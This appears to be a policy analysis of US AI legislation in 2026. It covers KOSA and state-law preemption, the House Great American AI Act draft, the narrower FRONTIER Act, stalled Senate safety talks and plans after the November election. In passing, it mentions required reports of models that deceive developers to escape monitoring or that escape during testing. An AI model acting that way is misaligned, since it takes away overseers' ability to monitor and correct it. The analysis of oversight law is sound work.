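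Blackburn's proposed trade would have further complicated this dispute. The KOSA text in her March draft let states go further than Congress to protect children, while the White House wanted to limit state AI laws. A state rule on children's use of chatbots is both a child-protection law and an AI law. In September 2026 California adopted such a rule, Adam's Law, which requires companion chatbots to have crisis procedures, parental controls and outside child-safety audits, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A federal law that combined KOSA with preemption would have had to specify whether states could keep such rules, or leave courts to decide.

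None of these disputes concerned catastrophic risk. But if Title VI was still in the package, it could not have become law until Congress resolved them, just as an argument about a privacy tribunal delayed Canada's AI act.

### Separate votes and the November election

Both bills that the White House had offered to support advanced separately. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June, according to S&P Global (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that included KOSA with the duty of care. Senators still had to settle their differences with the House, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The package would also require AI companies to offer family accounts so that parents could manage children's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online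 Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

In June the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was considering a package of children's safety and preemption bills, according to i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026). The unanimous vote in August suggests that he left preemption out, since Cantwell had firmly opposed combining the two.

These votes weakened the case for the trade. Senators who could get KOSA through committee without preemption had little reason to accept preemption in exchange for the bill. The White House could still offer the president's signature and pressure on House Republicans, which mattered because the House had left out the duty of care. But KOSA's sponsors could hope to restore that duty without giving up state AI laws.

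The trade had not become law by early December. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a large House majority in the November election (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. After that, a KOSA-only bill would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate if every Democrat supported it. A bill that preempts state AI laws would first need a Democratic House to schedule it, so the White House has a strong reason to seek a deal before January.

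States passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. California Governor Newsom signed 13 children's online safety bills in September, by Lau and colleagues' count. He also signed two laws that set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Each new state law adds to the patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about, but it also means that defenders of state laws would lose more in a trade.

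## The House AI draft, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks of 2026

In June 2026, the White House and Marsha Blackburn discussed a package that paired preemption of state AI laws with children's online safety. At about the same time, two House members published a draft that paired preemption with catastrophic-risk duties. Seven weeks later, they removed the risk duties from the draft and introduced them as a separate bill. Because the sponsors stayed the same, comparing the two texts helps show what happens to risk provisions when a bill's other subjects are removed.

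### The 269-page draft

According to LawAI, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, had motivated her. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan belonged to the House Energy and Commerce Committee but, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, held no leadership post on it, so they could not schedule a vote themselves.

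The frontier duties in the draft's first title closely followed the state laws and added the licensed auditors. The title also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models that developers volunteer. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the framework, reporting and audit duties would have expired after three years.

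The preemption clause had the same three-year limit. It covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, where development means anything a developer does before deployment. It would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI content, neither of which has much to do with catastrophes.

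The other three titles dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. DLA Piper lists 12 earlier bills whose provisions went into the draft, including bills on AI lessons in schools and liquid cooling for AI hardware. The draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. It would also have raised fines for fraud committed with AI, ordered a study of whether federal agencies pressure AI companies over content, and extended until 2035 the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

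Zweifel-Keegan called the result "a grab bag, not an omnibus". It left out copyright, although the White House wanted Congress to act on it, and children's safety, which the committee was already handling in separate bills.

### Who objected to what

The strongest public objections were to preemption. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standards in state laws into a federal maximum. His group had begun advertising in Trahan's home state before she released the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

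The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Its members include Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft contained one of Foushee's bills and two of Lieu's, but including them did not win the two members' support, whatever their reasons for opposing it. A research programme may be too small a concession for this kind of logroll to work.

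The White House was sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The sponsors therefore faced some critics who thought the draft took too much authority from the states and others who thought it required too much of developers. Removing the school and workforce provisions would not satisfy either group.

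The added subjects could still have caused trouble later. In the Senate, Rand Paul was already blocking a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, and the risk duties would have been caught in that dispute if they had arrived in the same bill. Provisions on schools, fraud and layoffs would also have given several other House committees a claim to review the bill.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

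Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It is 74 pages long and deals only with advanced AI. The same four members joined them, so dropping the other subjects had not changed the list of sponsors by the day of introduction. One of the four, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

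The sponsors also rewrote most of the risk provisions.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $50 million | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
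| Check that developers follow their frameworks | Licensed auditor, every six months | Independent auditor, every year |
| Check that safeguards are adequate | Licensed auditor, every six months | Licensed verifier, at least every six months, but only for the largest developers |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same, but $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
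| Power to stop a model | None for an agency | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws preempted | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years for most duties and for preemption | No expiry date |

*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong forum post, criticised the draft's thresholds for exempting well-funded laboratories that had no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence.

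The FRONTIER Act closes only part of the gap the post identified. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit, because those duties depend on revenue as well as spending.

The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but could not lower it or designate a model below it, as the European Commission can. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing.

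The House draft had one licensed auditor check both whether a large developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these checks. Large developers need only the first, which resembles the Illinois audit. The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The bill sets no penalty for a poor assessment alone, though regulations could require some corrections.

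The bill would give developers 72 hours to report incidents, as in New York and Illinois. They would also have to report a model that deceived them to escape monitoring in a way that raised catastrophic risk, which the draft had not covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, so a developer whose model escaped during testing could not argue, as it might in the EU, that the law applied only to products on the market.

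The largest addition would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use if he found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

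In return, companies would be assured that no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. LawAI had warned about the government using legally doubtful powers against AI companies without due process, and the clause would largely prevent that for this kind of risk.

The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the old one. California's law on training data would probably survive, and so might a state ban on releasing dangerous models, since a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. But the clause has no end date, and it protects developers of all sizes, so a state could not require catastrophic-risk audits even of developers too small to need them under federal law.

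### What got lost with the other subjects

The sponsors removed one provision that belonged with the risk duties, the draft's protection for whistleblowers across the AI industry. That protection had no expiry date, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, considered it the draft's best-designed part. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could report incidents confidentially through the channel open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it.

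The new bill also does less to establish and fund the office that would carry it out. It gives most of the work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* traces that post to a single line in the definitions. The bill authorises no general budget for the office, and the fees collected from developers would cover only the cost of registering them. The office would therefore need money from yearly spending bills to license and supervise verifiers.

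Advocates who had disliked the draft responded more favourably to the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong audits in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and the lack of whistleblower protections.

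Narrowing does not explain all of the improvements. Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, attributed them to advice from researchers and civil-society groups, who could have suggested the same changes to a 269-page bill. Narrowing probably helped more modestly, by giving critics less to read and sponsors fewer provisions to defend.

### Three senators try to write their own bill

Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a Senate bill separate from the House text. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week.

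The plan included a duty of care, which would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. This is broader than a requirement to write and follow a framework, because a company could follow its own framework and still fail to take reasonable care. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the government could have blocked the release of some models it considered unsafe, and developers could have challenged the decision in federal court.

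The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One Senate aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. Cruz described the bill as addressing biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar spoke more generally of the greatest risks from AI models. A narrow list of risks would have been awkward to apply, because the state laws require a single safety framework that covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Courts might have had to decide which parts of that framework a state could still require.

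Public alarm was rising quickly. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after industry leaders called for slower development. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

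In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened before the senators had a finished proposal. They had little time to write one, because the Senate expected to meet for three weeks before the November election, and the House for one. Work on children's safety also competed for that time and displaced one planned markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill.

President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were already adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new AI rules and made the effort look less worthwhile. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Opponents also blocked an attempt to pass a separate bill on an AI Safety Board.

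Nobody involved has said publicly which dispute stopped the talks. The president's opposition, the short calendar, preemption and testing could each have been enough. The talks did not stall over schools, layoffs or research, because the plan did not include them.

### Who should test the models

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department and already do classified weapons research. Negotiators were instead considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private verifiers, which developers would choose and pay.

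Committee jurisdiction explains only part of this disagreement. Cruz had a reason to prefer the Commerce Department because his committee oversees it, but Cantwell sits on the same committee and preferred the laboratories.

The case for private verifiers is that AI testing methods change faster than laws. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, favours the bill because it would license organisations to judge each developer's safeguards instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models with inadequate safeguards.

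Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) replies that a private market for this work does not yet exist. Its proposal for a federal framework would have the government do the testing first and hand it over gradually if approved private organisations become good enough. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports this concern. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. If the department used all 180 days, developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to do so, or longer if no qualified organisation applied.

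Government testing also has a weakness, because a future Congress or president could leave the testers without money or staff. A law could have public testers assess the most dangerous capabilities and private verifiers check a company's routine safeguards. The FRONTIER Act comes close to allowing this, but it creates no public testing programme of its own.

### Is preemption a rider or a price?

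Preemption does not make any model safer, which is the simplest reason to treat it as an unrelated goal. Its supporters tried twice in 2025 to pass it without safety duties. Obernolte also seems to have wanted preemption before he had a Democratic partner for it. On that reading, preemption was the original purpose, and adding the risk duties brought in Democratic votes.

The breadth of the June clause strengthens this argument. Congress can set a federal safety standard without overriding a state law on training data or stopping states from regulating developers that the federal duties leave out. The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from regulating those developers.

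The best case for the other view starts with the states' frontier laws, which cover the same subject as the federal duties. Companies that must publish one framework and file one set of reports can spend more effort on safety itself. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a similar point in a draft statute, writing that conflict among state rules "fragments safety practices". Developers also have a reason to accept stricter duties if those duties are uniform, and Republicans who dislike regulation can defend the bill as a way to reduce the number of rules.

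The industry's interest in a federal law is clear. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But the argument that a federal law is needed to avoid conflicting state rules is weaker for catastrophic risk than for most AI subjects. The three states' laws are so similar that a company can already meet many of their requirements with the same work. The main benefit of preemption would be to prevent stricter state laws in the future.

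Whether a clause that overrides state AI rules is a rider depends on what it puts in their place. The 2025 moratorium was close to a pure rider because it removed state protections and replaced them with nothing. The FRONTIER Act's clause is better described as part of a trade. The public would give up state rules on disclosure, audits and reporting in exchange for faster reports than in California, stronger reviews of the largest developers and a federal power to stop a model. The public would give up more than necessary, however, because the clause has no expiry date and protects small developers.

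Conceding preemption is worthwhile only if it wins the necessary votes, and there is little evidence that it did. While the senators were still offering preemption, Trump suggested he would reject new rules. No sponsor has tested how many Republicans would support the catastrophic-risk duties without preemption.

### After the November election

Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November that would let states keep stronger laws, making the federal duties a minimum. California's 15-day reporting deadline would matter little beside a 72-hour federal one, but Illinois could keep any audit rule stricter than the federal one. The revisions would answer Carson's objection to the June draft. They would also remove the "uniform national standard" that Obernolte's office had presented as one of the bill's main benefits. An outline for another bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared the same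 day.

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are under pressure to act on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan they could start on their first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

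Hickenlooper wanted outside evaluation of models, action on cyber and biological risks, and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He also proposed a select committee on AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's reply, which included compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers. Van Hollen also addressed the cost of data centres, export controls and the AI industry's finances, and praised a competition bill aimed at large online platforms.

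Those subjects could go into separate bills, as they mostly did in California. But if a new majority had one widely demanded AI bill, that bill would tend to attract them. The 12 bills in the June draft will need new sponsors or another bill to carry them when the current Congress ends. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how to proceed. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, shows that the subject was still on their agenda.

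The change of control would affect both unresolved disputes. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which improves the prospects for testing at the national laboratories. House Democrats could pass Trahan's revised bill without Republican votes, but it would still need four Republican votes in the Senate. Trump could then veto it, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers.
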